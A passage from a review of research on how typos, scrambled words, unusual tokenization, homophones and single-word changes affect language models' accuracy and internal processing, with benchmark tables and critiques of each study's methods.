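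Losses were generally smaller in languages that use the Latin alphabet. In Russian, Gemma lost 12% of its score and OLMo lost 16%, even though Russian is well represented online, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. Losses also depended on the task. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at the 10% rate, but its accuracy on maths problems fell from about 40% to about 27% at the 70% rate.

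The source of the typos can matter as much as their number. Zhao and colleagues gave a four-billion-parameter Gemma model the same maths problems with typos from three sources:

| Source of typos | 10% rate | 40% rate | 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters, ignoring the keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Corrections in Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

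At the 10% rate, the two realistic sources did less harm than random letters, perhaps because the model's training text contained similar typos. At higher rates, the Wikipedia edits were much more harmful than MulTypo's. Zhao and colleagues note that some Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which may explain some of it too, since changing a number in a maths problem can change the answer.

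### Wrong syllables in Korean and wrong words in Japanese

Typing in Korean and Japanese produces errors that typing in English does not. Korean writers type individual letters, and the computer assembles them into syllable blocks. For example, the letters for g, a and m form the single block 감 ("gam"). If the writer misses the m, the block becomes 가 ("ga"), which is also a normal syllable, though the misspelling may not be a real word.

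Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put such errors into 35,030 four-option exam questions. They edited 5% to 25% of the syllables, or of the spaces when removing spaces, and left the answer options unchanged. The table shows accuracy averaged over five rates within that range.

| Model | Clean | Letter replaced | Final consonant dropped | Letter repeated | Spaces removed | Letters swapped |
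|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9% | 39.1% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 45.6% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5% | 46.8% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Whether an edit keeps the original syllables intact explains the harm better than whether the result looks like normal text. Repeating a letter or removing a space keeps the syllables intact, while the other three edits destroy them. Repeating a letter leaves a visible stray letter but lowered scores by no more than 1.9 points. Dropping a final consonant always leaves a normal-looking syllable, yet it lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.2 points. Swapping letters breaks the block into loose letters and lowered scores by as much or more.

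How often each error occurs in real typing matters too. In a corpus of Korean keyboard errors, Lee and Lee found that 43.5% involved missing spaces, which the models handled almost perfectly, and only 3.9% involved swapped letters.

Japanese provides a more direct test of real-word errors. Most people type Japanese in Roman letters, and software converts the sounds into written words. Typing "sanka" can produce the word for "participation" or "oxidation", so a writer who accepts the wrong suggestion ends up with a real but unintended word. Mistyping the Roman letters may instead produce nonsense.

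In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. They applied each kind of edit to 10% of the characters or words it could affect.

| Edit | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Wrong key | "tango" (word) typed as "hango" | 54.2% |
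| Two keys swapped | "sanka" (participation) typed as "sanak" | 56.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "participation" becomes "oxidation" | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | "tanh" partly turns into Japanese letters | 60.9% |
| Wide characters | "AI" in double-width letters | 61.0% |

The wrong but valid words lowered scores by only 0.4 points, or one or two questions per model, while typos that garbled the conversion lowered them by 4.7 and 6.7 points. In one question, "As of 2024, currently" became "As of 2024, original sin", and the model still chose the right games console.

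These results count against any general claim that real-word errors are more dangerous than non-words, but they are weaker evidence about slips like "not" for "now". The program replaced only words in prepared sets of homophones, so questions without such a word may have stayed unchanged. The replacements also tended to make no sense in the sentence, as with "logistic session" for "logistic regression", and none of the study's examples reverses the meaning as "not" for "now" does.

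The garbled words lowered accuracy more on a test of common sense, where the average fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped keys and to 73.0% with wrong keys. The test's questions are short, so each word probably matters more. Homophones lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points there too.

### Which words do the damage

Romanou and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting a prompt's stop words, which some attacks never edit. This lowered the eight models' scores by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. Claude's score fell slightly more than it did with typos in half the prompt's words (4.56 points against 4.28). Measuring each word's importance by deleting it alone could miss this effect, because each word may matter little while the others remain. But the test does not show that any single stop word is important, since it removed them all together.

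Eisenberg, Gannot and Chazan (2026) tested in more detail which misspelled words matter, using an audio system. Their program, described in *Textraction*, isolates sounds from a recording according to a written request, such as "keep the soft male speaker" and "exclude the running motor vehicle engine". A text encoder with 33 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has, turns the request into vectors that guide the audio processing.

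They measured quality as the ratio of the wanted sound's energy to the error's, in decibels. At 10 decibels the wanted sound has ten times the energy of the error, and at 0 the two are equal. Each of their five tasks had 400 requests. When 25% of the words of at least three letters had typos, average quality on the three extraction tasks fell from 9.5 decibels to between 5.6 and 7.2, depending on the kind of typo. The share of outputs closer to the opposite request than to the right one rose from 0.8% to between 7.2% and 11.7%.

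The researchers then misspelled either every instruction word, such as "keep" or "exclude", or every other word, which they call description words. These are the results for recordings from one microphone, when the request identified sounds by features such as loudness:

| Words misspelled | Average number per request | Quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.93 dB | |
| Every instruction word | 2.2 | 2.70 dB | 7.23 dB |
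| Every description word | 8.8 | −2.06 dB | 11.99 dB |

Misspelling the description words did the most harm in total, and across the three extraction tasks it switched 36.0% of outputs to the opposite sound. But there were four times as many description words as instruction words. The loss per word was about 3.3 decibels for instruction words and 1.4 for description words. This comparison is rough because losses from several typos may not add up evenly.

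How much the instruction words matter also depends on the task. When the request identified a speaker by position, misspelling the instruction words lowered performance by only 0.2 decibels, because the instruction was always to extract the speaker described.

Eisenberg and colleagues did not test synonym swaps with the finished system, but their encoder illustrates why wording can mislead a model. Before they adapted it, the encoder rated a request with similar wording but the opposite instruction as closer to the original (average similarity 0.989) than a paraphrase (0.957). Training on examples of both raised the paraphrase's similarity to 0.991 and lowered the opposite request's to −0.541. This training taught the encoder to cope with new wording, but the typo results show that it did not make the encoder robust to misspellings.

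### Model size and newer models

Larger models usually lose less accuracy from typos, but not always. At MulTypo's 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score on clean text and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo's losses fell from 9.5% to 4.3% as the models grew, while Qwen's rose from 5.7% to 8.2% and then fell back to 5.7%. In Brittlebench, typos lowered Qwen 4B's score by 9.3 points and Qwen 32B's by 7.5.

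Comparing losses in percentage points can make small models look more robust than they are. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, so one that scores just above that can't fall much further. In the Japanese tests, wrong-key typos lowered the accuracy of the Japanese model Sarashina 0.5B from 35.2% to 33.1%, and that of the larger Sarashina 3B from 69.8% to 63.8%. The smaller model lost fewer points (2.1 against 6.0) but a larger share of its lead over guessing (21% against 13%). The Korean results are a clearer exception to the usual pattern, since swapped letters lowered the accuracy of EXAONE 7.8B more than that of EXAONE 2.4B by either measure.

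Among the models in Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least accuracy from typos. Romanou and colleagues also tested it with and without written reasoning, using typos, deleted stop words and random spaces. These edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4. They left out questions where they couldn't extract an answer, so these losses can't be compared directly with those in the main table.

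Lee and Lee tested two larger models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Errors within syllables still did more harm than missing spaces. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, whose performance may well drop less.

### What average accuracy hides

Edits correct some wrong answers by accident, so accuracy may fall only slightly even when many answers change. In a test of 1,000 questions, a three-point fall could mean that typos made 30 right answers wrong, or that they made 100 right answers wrong and 70 wrong answers right. Gemma's English score in the MulTypo tests rose slightly with typos, from 56.4 to 57.5. This is probably because accidental corrections outnumbered or outweighed new errors, not because typos helped the model understand the questions.

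Romanou and colleagues measure this instability by splitting the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

total variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part comes from questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. This part's share of the total is the model's brittleness score. Suppose two models each answer a clean and an edited version of two questions. One model gets the first question right both times and the second wrong both times, so its score is 0%. The other gets the first question right only when it is clean and the second right only when it is edited, so its score is 100%. Both models have 50% accuracy before and after the edits.

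The brittleness score was about one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial models. These scores combine all the edits in Brittlebench, including quotation marks around the prompt, which harmed some open models more than typos did. The researchers also ran each version only once, so any random variation in a model's answers counts as brittleness.

The score Y also misses some changes. It stays at 0 when an edit moves a model from one wrong answer to another, and at 1 when the model becomes less sure of the right answer but still chooses it. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* measures this loss of certainty with the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the model still picks that answer, accuracy does not change, but the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.11 to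 0.69. In the French tests, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but their negative log-likelihood did not necessarily rise less. One of the larger models, Gemma 3 27B, lost less accuracy from heavy typos than from light ones while its negative log-likelihood increased.

The same problem affects the comparison between typos and rewording. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.7 points of accuracy when Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions, so rewording must have changed the outcome for at least 2.7% of them on average. They do not report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The near-zero losses in their table show that rewording rarely lowers overall accuracy, but individual answers may still have changed often.

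## Measurements inside the model

Each layer of a language model takes a vector for every token, updates it using the vectors of earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers call these vectors hidden states. Comparing the hidden states for an original text and an edited one can show how much the edit changes the model's processing, even when the final answer stays the same.

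### Typos and synonym swaps in the same passages

*How Perturbations Propagate* appears to be the only study that measures hidden states after both typos and synonym swaps. It applied neighbouring-key typos and WordNet synonyms to the same Wikipedia passages and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models. To measure the change in output, the researchers took the edit distance between the model's outputs for the original and edited passages and divided it by the length of the longer output. A score of 0 means that the outputs are identical. These are the scores for the smallest GPT-2:

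| Edit rate | Typos | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.514 | 0.130 |
| 30% | 0.796 | 0.421 |
| 50% | 0.852 | 0.543 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the typo rate applies to characters, so at 5% a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing a typo. A fairer comparison is typos at 5% with synonyms at 30%, and typos still changed the output more (0.514 against 0.421).

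Even this comparison may favour the synonyms. WordNet has no entries for words such as "the" and "of", and the paper doesn't specify whether the synonym rate counts them. If these words are counted, a 50% synonym rate might replace only about a quarter of the words, roughly the share that typos affect at the 5% rate. Those two conditions have similar scores (0.543 for synonyms and 0.514 for typos), so the difference per changed word could be small.

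The hidden states of GPT-2 also changed more with typos than with synonyms, as measured by centred kernel alignment. This method compares the overall arrangement of two sets of vectors, matching them by position in the text. But a typo that adds a token shifts every later token by one place, so the method compares the vectors of different words. Synonyms can add tokens too, but probably do so less often. The researchers acknowledge that their figures combine this misalignment with real changes in the hidden states.

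Other studies of models' internal processing test misspelled, scrambled or oddly split words, but not synonym swaps. They help explain why typos do damage, but can't show that synonym swaps do less.

### How much accuracy typos cost

Zhu and colleagues give the fullest account of how a typo leads to a wrong answer. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (maths problems), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). They repeated each test with three random samples.

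In the words they selected, they either replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. As a comparison, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a question without misspelling anything. This is how accuracy on GSM8K changed at the 10% rate:

| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
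| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that problems that take several steps of reasoning are the most vulnerable. That is true for swapped letters, partly because some swaps change the numbers in a problem. But with wrong-key typos, three of the four models lost more points on PIQA than on GSM8K.

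A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost one point on GSM8K from wrong-key typos but 13 from swapped letters. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, using 100 questions from each benchmark. Wrong-key typos lowered its average accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 with it.

They suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The individual results only partly fit this explanation. Most of the extra loss from wrong-key typos came from HellaSwag, where the model has to pick an ending. On PIQA, reasoning cut the loss from 16 points to 8. The overall difference is about 22 questions out of 400. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction for Claude Opus 4.5, so it is unclear whether reasoning generally makes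 typos more harmful.

### Fragmentation or extra length

A misspelled question usually has more tokens than the original, so a model might do worse just because its input is longer. The filler results are evidence against this explanation, and Zhu and colleagues also tested it more directly. They gave 500 maths problems to Llama 3.1 8B and padded one version with neutral words until it had as many tokens as the misspelled versions. Their fragmentation measure is the number of new tokens an edit introduces, divided by the number of tokens in the original.

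| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Wrong key | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

This is weak evidence that fragmentation lowers accuracy. Wrong-key typos lowered accuracy by only two points more than padding did, which is ten questions out of 500 and could easily be chance. Swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as wrong keys, yet the model did better with them than with padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped-letter result doesn't fit.

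The losses are also far smaller than in the main test, where the same model at the same edit rate fell to 51.8% with wrong keys and 42.0% with swapped letters. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 results from questions that the models had answered correctly before the edits. When fragmentation was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.93 times as high. After they accounted for the change in length, the figure rose to 2.84. But they pooled results from four edit rates, ranging from 5% to 30% of words. More typos produce both more fragments and more wrong answers, so the association may partly reflect the number of misspelled words.

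A test with other kinds of error shows that fragmentation doesn't always do harm. Zhu and colleagues gave 100 maths problems to Llama 3.3 70B, containing either homophones, which speech recognition software often confuses, or the kind of character errors that scanning software makes.

| Edit | Rate | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 95% |
| Homophones | 10% | 0% | 93% |
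| Homophones | 20% | 0% | 94% |
| Wrong key | 10% | 3.5% | 90% |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 4.8% | 79% |
| Scanning confusions | 10% | 6.1% | 91% |
| Scanning confusions | 20% | 15.4% | 93% |

Scanning errors at the 20% rate caused over three times as much fragmentation as swapped letters but lowered accuracy by only two points. The researchers attribute this to scanning errors producing familiar pieces and swapped letters producing unfamiliar ones. This is plausible, but they do not measure how familiar the pieces are. With 100 problems, differences of a few points mean little, and only the loss from swapped letters is clearly larger.

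The homophones did almost no harm, as in the Japanese tests. Many words have no homophone, though, and the paper doesn't report how many words the program replaced. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of real-word errors that reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Attention to misspelled words

Layers combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, an attention head scores the tokens up to and including that one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the updated vector. Each layer has several heads, which can weight tokens differently.

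Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to misspelled words, which they call the diversion ratio. With letters swapped in 10% of words, it ranged from 10.1% in Llama 3.1 8B to 30.7% in Qwen3.5 9B. With letters swapped in 30% of words, it ranged from 17.2% to 52.7%. Filler words never received more than 2.5%. In one maths problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments of the misspelled words received 67% of the attention in four middle layers of Llama, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

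These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how much attention the same words would have received if spelled correctly. At the 30% rate, three of the four models gave the misspelled words less than 30% of their attention. A later experiment provides a more useful comparison. The misspelled fragments received 12.1% of the attention, while the matching tokens in the clean text received 7.9%. Typos therefore seem to draw extra attention, but the increase in that experiment was about four percentage points.

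The amount of diverted attention also does not explain which tasks lose the most accuracy. Llama's diversion ratio was lower on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but its accuracy fell much further on GSM8K.

### Restoring attention and token vectors

To find out whether misplaced attention causes errors, Zhu and colleagues first reduced the attention to tokens whose hidden states were far from the average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points, and they conclude that the model needs the fragments to work out the intended words. But their formula at least halves every token's attention weight, so it also weakens attention to correctly spelled words, which may explain part of the drop.

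A better experiment ran the same model on the clean problem and on a version with swapped letters. The researchers matched each token in the misspelled version to a token in the clean one. They then gave the misspelled run the clean run's attention scores, the clean tokens' input vectors, or both.

Matching the tokens required a correction to the attention scores. If the single token "young" corresponds to the two fragments "you" and "neg", copying its score to both would give the word twice its proper weight. Subtracting log 2 from each score halves each fragment's weight before rescaling. For a word split into K fragments, the correction is log K.

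They measured how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after the change − accuracy with typos) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

A recovery of 100% would bring the model back to its clean accuracy, and a negative figure means the change lowered its accuracy further. Each model answered 100 problems.

| Model | Accuracy lost to typos | Clean attention | Clean vectors | Both |
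|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 points | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 points | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 points | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone lowered Llama's score by about another 14 points, and the drop was statistically clear in every model except Mistral. Restoring the vectors alone clearly helped only Llama, while restoring both clearly helped every model except Qwen. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and token content depend on each other, since attention to the right position is useless if the content there is wrong.

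That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment also creates combinations that would never occur in normal use. Attention scores computed for one set of tokens may do harm when applied to another, whether or not the typos diverted any attention. Llama's recovery with both changes is also very uncertain and could be anywhere from 41% to 103%. Most of the benefit for Llama came from correcting the vectors, so the clearest cause of its errors is that it received the wrong tokens, and the evidence that diverted attention is a separate cause is weaker.

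### Typos in relevant and irrelevant sentences

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the position of typos in a problem matters. They used GSM-IC, a set of maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added, and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an irrelevant passage of equal length.

Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on average across the four models, while those in the irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The misspelled words drew attention in both cases, which is further evidence that diverted attention isn't harmful in itself.

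Here, typos did little harm in sentences the model didn't need to solve the problem. Words in such sentences should have low deletion scores, so the result is good evidence that a word's importance helps predict how much harm an ordinary typo in it will do. This fits the earlier analysis of non-word errors, which act roughly like deletions.

The test doesn't show that importance scores can rank the words within a relevant sentence. In "The committee has now approved the drug", the word "now" is part of the relevant text but has a low deletion score. Swapping two of its letters can't turn it into "not", so the test would not have included that error.

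### Correct spelling in unusual pieces

Researchers can separate the effect of splitting a word from the effect of wrong letters by giving a model correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions split into single letters. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, Gemma 2 9B lost between 3.5 and 7.8 points of accuracy, and Qwen2.5 7B lost between 2.3 and 9.1. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost between 30.8 and 35.8 points. Even extreme splitting therefore does only moderate harm to some models, provided all the letters are correct.

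The models seem to compensate by rebuilding the words. Yang and colleagues compared each letter's hidden state at every layer with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches for any letter. Gemma recovered about 96% of the tokens at its best layer, Qwen just over half, and Llama between 56% and 71%.

To test whether the models use these rebuilt words, the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that corresponded to each one. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed it from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started later. Preventing the letters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers reduced recovery. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but had rebuilt only about a quarter of them in its early layers, which may help explain why it did so badly.

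*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measures how much layer 1's attention contributes to joining the pieces of a word. The researchers split words so that pairs ended in the same piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They then copied the output of layer 1's attention at the final piece from one word's run to the other's. By layer 30, this had closed 50.8% of the gap between the two hidden states. Doing the same with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2%, so this early attention matters much more for joining the pieces of a word than for combining separate words.

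Models learn part of this ability during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, on programming prompts at successive stages of its training. They measured how far unusual splits and typos moved the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Training reduced the average movement for both kinds of edit in every layer they show except the last, where it grew.

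A model may represent two versions of a prompt similarly in its middle layers and still produce different outputs. *TokDrift* (2025) found a similar pattern when only the naming style or spacing of program code changed. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hidden states for the two versions of the code had almost nothing in common at the input, became similar in the middle layers, and diverged again at the end.

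Jain and colleagues also gave the finished OLMo model several versions of each programming task and counted a success if any version led to a working program. The success rate was lower with unusual splits than with typos, however many versions they tried. Unusual splits can therefore do considerable harm even when every letter is correct. But they also lengthened the prompts more than the typos did, so we can't tell from this test which does more harm per extra token.

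### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

If models can rebuild words from pieces, particular parts of the network may also correct misspellings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for such parts in ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models received a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and had to name the word ("cygnet"). The researchers kept only definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, as measured by its gradient.

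They looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that respond to a typo but not to splitting alone. For each definition, they therefore also made a version with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the misspelled one, such as "y" + "oung" to match "you" + "neg". A neuron's score was

average activation with the typo − the larger of its average activations with the clean and split versions

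The "typo neurons" were the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. In Llama and Qwen, many of them were in the last layers, while Gemma had more in the early layers. All three families also had many in the middle layers, where models combine information from across the text.

The researchers then switched these neurons off and compared the effect with switching off an equal number of random neurons:

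| Model | Definitions | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | with typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | with typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | with typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on clean definitions at least as much as on misspelled ones, so these neurons are useful but are not a separate spelling corrector. The researchers suggest that the neurons also handle general features of grammar and word structure. Their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts, since both would respond more strongly than usual.

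The results for attention heads are less clear. The heads that changed most after a typo tended to spread their attention more widely over the text, which might help a model work out a misspelled word from its context. Switching off these heads did more harm than switching off random ones in the smallest Gemma model, but less harm in the two larger models. In the largest, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell to 67% with these heads off and to 33% with random heads off.

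A typo can also change the hidden states even when the model still answers correctly. Lee and Lee compared the average hidden state for misspelled Korean questions with the averages for clean questions that the model got right and wrong. Misspellings shifted the hidden states in a distinct direction whether or not the answer was right, so a typo doesn't simply have the same effect as making the question harder.

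### Scrambled words

Studies of scrambled words show that how well a model recovers a word depends on how badly it is scrambled. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) shuffled some or all of the inner letters of long words, such as turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". At each layer of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the original word and that of the scrambled word's last token. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

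At the input, the scrambled and original words had unrelated vectors, but the vectors grew more similar from layer to layer. By the final layer, their similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the largest model, the similarity for badly scrambled words rose at first, then fell in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to treat the scrambled words as different words from the originals.

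The rest of the sentence made little difference. When the researchers replaced every other word with an underscore, the model recovered the scrambled words about as well as before. The typo-neuron study, however, found many of its neurons in layers that use wider context. Word length may explain the difference. The words in the scrambling test had at least ten letters, and a long word usually has enough letters left in place to identify it. Context probably matters more for short words, because a misspelled short word may be equally close to several possible words.

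Scrambling a word's inner letters can produce another valid word, as with "form" and "from". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Of nearly 1.1 million distinct word forms, only 1,372 (0.12%) share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another form. These include some very common words, such as "there" and "three", so the proportion of sentences containing one is much larger.

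The researchers then hid these words in about 2.55 million sentences and used BERT to pick each missing word from the possible words. It picked correctly 96.58% of the time. Context is therefore usually enough to tell "form" from "from", which rarely fit the same place in a sentence.

The result can't be extended to "now" and "not", which aren't rearrangements of the same letters and often fit the same gap, as in "has now approved" and "has not approved". The test was also easier than reading a real error because BERT's input had a blank in place of the wrong word.

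### Vectors based on spelling

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, tested computing each token's vector from the token's bytes and their positions instead of learning each vector separately. The token "now" gets an entry for n in first place, o in second and w in third. A learned transformation then converts these entries into the vector that the model's layers receive. The method keeps the usual tokenizer, so a misspelled word still splits into unusual tokens, but tokens with similar spelling start with similar vectors.

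Shravan trained two small models of 124 million parameters, one with spelling-based vectors and one with ordinary ones, and gave them 110 pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a typo such as "capitla" for "capital". The most likely next token stayed the same in 61 pairs (55.5%) with spelling-based vectors and 52 (47.3%) with ordinary ones. The difference is only nine pairs, from a single trained model of each kind, so the advantage is uncertain. On three other measures, typos also changed the model's predictions and hidden states less with spelling-based vectors.

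The drawback is that unrelated words with similar spelling, such as Shravan's example of "nation" and "notion", also start close together. "Now" and "not" share two of their three letters in the same places, so their cosine similarity before the learned transformation is 2/3 (ignoring the space that usually precedes a word). "Now" and "currently" have no letter in the same place, so their similarity is 0. The design helps a model recover from a non-word typo, but the later layers must do more to distinguish "now" from "not".

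## Tests with edits that make a different valid word or number

When an edit produces a different valid word or number, a model can take a typo literally or ignore a deliberate change. If a recipe says to "bake the loaf in the open for 40 minutes", readers will know that the writer meant "oven", but a model might recommend baking outdoors. A model might also give the largest total after a teacher has rewritten a well-known exam question to ask for the smallest.

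A model that readily corrects unlikely words will handle the recipe well but may get the exam question wrong. A fair test therefore has to specify what the writer meant, and several of the tests below do not.

### Changing one word in a programming task

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether models respond to intended changes. They changed single words, such as "max" to "min", in the descriptions of 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Models then wrote a Python program for each edited problem, and the researchers ran it on the tests for the original problem. They took a pass as a sign that the model had reused the familiar solution, and a failure as a sign that it had reacted to the edit.

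By this measure, models reacted to the edit in only 54% of cases. This figure comes from three of the study's six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). To save money, the researchers ran the other three, all reasoning models, only in a version of the test that hid the name of the function to be written.

Claude Sonnet 4 also chose the edits. The researchers told it to act as a professor whose students had seen the old exam, and to replace exactly one word so that the question looked similar but old solutions would fail. It did this up to ten times per problem, each time starting from the previous version. The researchers did not work out correct answers for the new problems and acknowledge that the old tests might still fit some of them.

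The scoring therefore can't show how many models understood the edit. A program that passes may be correct if the new word made no difference to the tests, and one that fails may solve the new problem, solve neither problem, or contain a bug. Between 8% and 15% of the programs for unedited problems failed too.

The 54% figure also combines all the steps. By the tenth step, most models passed fewer than 30% of the original tests, compared with 46% overall. They must have passed more often in the early steps, so the share that reacted to a single changed word was probably below 54%.

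The function's name may explain some of the reused solutions. If the description asks for the minimum but the function is still called something like "maxProfit", a model may notice the new word and still follow the name. Replacing the name with the neutral "solved" lowered the median pass rate from 46% to 34%. In a separate test that kept the name, models passed 85% of the time even as the researchers deleted more and more of the description, so the name and the starting code were often enough to identify the problem. With the name hidden, the reasoning models passed the original tests 1.6 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions, which could be chance.

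### Familiar puzzles with one phrase changed

Puzzles whose correct answer changes in a known way provide better evidence. For *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 17 people collected simple Chinese puzzles and changed each one as little as possible so that it needed a completely different solution. One puzzle asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other will meet. Changing a single Chinese character makes the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

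The researchers tested 23 models on 158 pairs of text puzzles, with GPT-4o grading the answers. They also considered whether models might be treating the changes as typos and answering the question that the user probably meant. To check, they repeated the test with an instruction that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow its literal wording. These are the average scores:

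| Instruction | Original puzzles | Changed puzzles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 20.9% | 52 points |
| Follow the literal wording | 69.8% | 25.7% | 44 points |

The instruction removed only a small part of the gap, so typo correction is unlikely to be the main cause. The models seem to have repeated the solution to a puzzle they knew. The check is imperfect because 32 of the text puzzles have no solution, and telling a model that such a problem is correct may discourage it from saying that the cars never meet.

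All of these models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones have made similar mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should normally switch doors. In this variant the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives a few informal examples from November 2025. Leading models could by then count the r's in "strawberry", but Gemini miscounted when given an extra r in the word and a distracting parenthesis.

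### Adding "not" to a question

A typo that turns "now" into "not" reverses a sentence for a model only if the model responds to "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that models often don't. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, making pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The table shows how often models repeated an answer that had been correct for the original question.

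| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 39.7% |
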